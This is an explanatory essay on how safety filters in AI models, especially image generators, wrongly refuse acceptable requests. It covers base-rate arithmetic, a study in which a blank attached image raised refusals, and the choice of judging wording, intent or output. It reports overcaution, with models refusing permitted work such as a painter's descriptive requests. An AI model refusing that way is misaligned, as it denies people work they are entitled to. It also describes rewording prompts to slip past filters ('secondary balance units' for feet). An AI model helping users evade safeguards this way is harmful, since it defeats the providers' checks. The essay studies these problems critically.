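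Zhang and colleagues found that a black image produced 22 percentage points more refusals than a white one in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and that a large blank image produced 16 points more than a small one in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. People may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive matters, which would make an attachment weak evidence of risk, but that wouldn't explain why a blank image's colour or size matters. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced refusals by only 6 to 12 points in the three models that had reacted to it.

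The blank image had not affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a system message that mentioned an attached file did. The model refused 14% of the borderline requests with nothing attached and 40% when that message was added, although part of the increase came from simply having a system message.

Three open models showed no significant rise in refusals of borderline requests when the blank image was present. In one of them, Pixtral-12B, harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%. Since the same image made some models stricter and another laxer, the reaction seems unlikely to reflect the actual risk of a request.

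The models in this study answered in text, so the 63% figure doesn't apply to requests for pictures. But the study shows how a safeguard against rewording could block legitimate requests. If developers train a model on evasive prompts that describe sheen, ridges and slow movement, it may learn to refuse that style of description, as models can learn to refuse particular words. It would then score well on evasive prompts but also refuse the painter's legitimate request.

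### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are violating. Its safeguard has a recall of 90%, so it catches 900 and misses 100. It also has a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds low, but there are 999,000 acceptable requests and 1% of those is 9,990. The safeguard blocks 10,890 requests altogether, and only 900 of them, about 8%, are violating. In general, if π is the share of requests that are violating, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

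share of blocks that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same million requests show what happens when the provider changes the safeguard:

| Recall | False positive rate | Violating requests caught | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

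Higher recall hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct, because few violating requests are left to catch. If the provider raises recall from 90% to 99% by accepting a 5% false positive rate, it catches 90 more violating requests but blocks 39,960 more acceptable ones, or 444 for each extra catch.

Test results can hide this problem. On a test set in which half the requests break the rules, 99% of the original safeguard's blocks would be right. Readers often can't correct for the difference using published figures. OpenAI reports recall for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts it designed to cause violations, but gives no false positive rate for ordinary requests, so outsiders can't work out how many of the product's blocks are mistakes.

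A low average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose that 10,000 of the acceptable requests come from people who describe surfaces and movement for their work, such as painters, and that the safeguard blocks 30% of them. Those 3,000 refusals would be part of the 9,990 mistakes. The false positive rate for everyone else would be about 0.7%, and the overall rate would still be 1%. Similarly, most of the added refusals in the blank-image study were of borderline requests.

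Whether the blocks are worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to let a violating request through than to block an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the point at which a safeguard pays for itself:

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (increase in harmless requests refused / decrease in harmful requests answered)

For the original safeguard, this is 999 × (0.01/0.90), or about 11. The safeguard is therefore worth having if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful block, which seems plausible for graphic violence and very likely for worse material. For the blank image and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second term is 51/18. If one in every thousand borderline requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 2,800 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the added caution.

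The harm of a wrongful block is easy to underestimate because nobody sees the missing picture. OpenAI's head of model behaviour argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that broad restrictions feel safe partly because companies rarely count the ideas that users never get to try. She also gave an example of a wrongful block that insulted people. Before OpenAI clarified its rules, the model refused to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive.

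### Judging the words, the intent or the picture

A provider has to decide whether its safeguard should check the wording of the request, the user's apparent intent, or the resulting image.

The best argument for judging words is that users can know the rule in advance. If "cervix" is on the list, everyone who types it gets the same result, and nobody has to guess their motives. The check also takes little compute, but it is easy to evade. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes image models trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models refused most prompts containing the word "feet", but all but one never refused "secondary balance units", which meant the same thing. Adding ordinary physical terms to the list would block the painter's requests.

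Judging intent fits company policies, most of which make exceptions for a good purpose. In its October 2025 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ruled out "extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is still its formal framework for model behaviour. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", so calling something fiction is not enough, but Google also considers artistic, educational, documentary and scientific uses.

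Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking the rules. Someone who rewords a request to try to get a forbidden picture may therefore break the policy even if the generator returns a harmless one.

A safeguard can only infer intent from the conversation. A dishonest user can claim to be a medical illustrator, while an honest one may not realise that a request for red glaze needs explaining. Unusual wording is some evidence of evasion, but given the base rates above, most people who use it will still be innocent.

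Judging the finished picture avoids much of this guesswork because the wording no longer matters, and output checks have the best record against harmful requests in harmless wording, as the previous section described. But they can also be overcautious. In *OVERT*, FLUX relied on an output check, which the researchers set to its lowest tolerance, and it refused 86.5% of the harmless violence prompts. The intended use of a picture also isn't always clear from the picture alone. An image of a wound may be appropriate in a surgical manual but not in a message to the person who was injured. For the gravest material, such as sexual images of children, a provider also has good reason not to generate the picture at all.

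A request for the dark red liquid on a white floor from the previous section might describe only the liquid, the floor and the light. It could come from a film crew planning a shot of spilt wine, or from someone who hopes for blood. A rule about words passes both requests, or blocks both if the provider has banned "red liquid". A rule about intent can pass the film crew's request if they have already discussed the wine, but without that conversation there is no way to tell the two requests apart. A rule about the picture also treats both users alike, but if it passes the result because it looks like wine, neither user has received a picture of blood.

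Even if the result looks like blood, it may not break the policy. A puddle with no body or injury is hardly the "extreme gore" in OpenAI's rule. Google lists "excessive blood" among the things Gemini should not produce, and a reviewer could argue either way about a puddle. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* require all content to be safe for work, which leaves even more to judgement. Adobe, whose rules cover published work, considers the nature of the depiction, such as whether it is fine art, and may mark gory work as private or mature instead of removing it. A safeguard that correctly detects a hint of blood could therefore still block a request the policy allows.

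For most violent content, safeguards should base the decision on the generated image, because it is the best evidence of what the user would receive. Checking the prompt is still useful for stopping openly harmful requests early. Intent matters most when the image is close to the limit of what is allowed, because a credible medical or artistic purpose can then justify showing it. If a prompt uses odd physical descriptions, the safeguard should check the image more closely rather than block the request.

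The base-rate example gives a rough estimate of how much that would help. Suppose the service sends the 10,890 flagged requests to the generator and a second safeguard checks the pictures. If every violating request produces a violating picture, and the check catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 5% of the others, the service blocks 810 violating pictures and about 500 acceptable ones. About 62% of the blocked pictures are then violations, and about 9,500 people with acceptable requests get pictures they would otherwise have been denied. However, 90 more violating pictures get through, and the service uses computing power to generate pictures that nobody will see.
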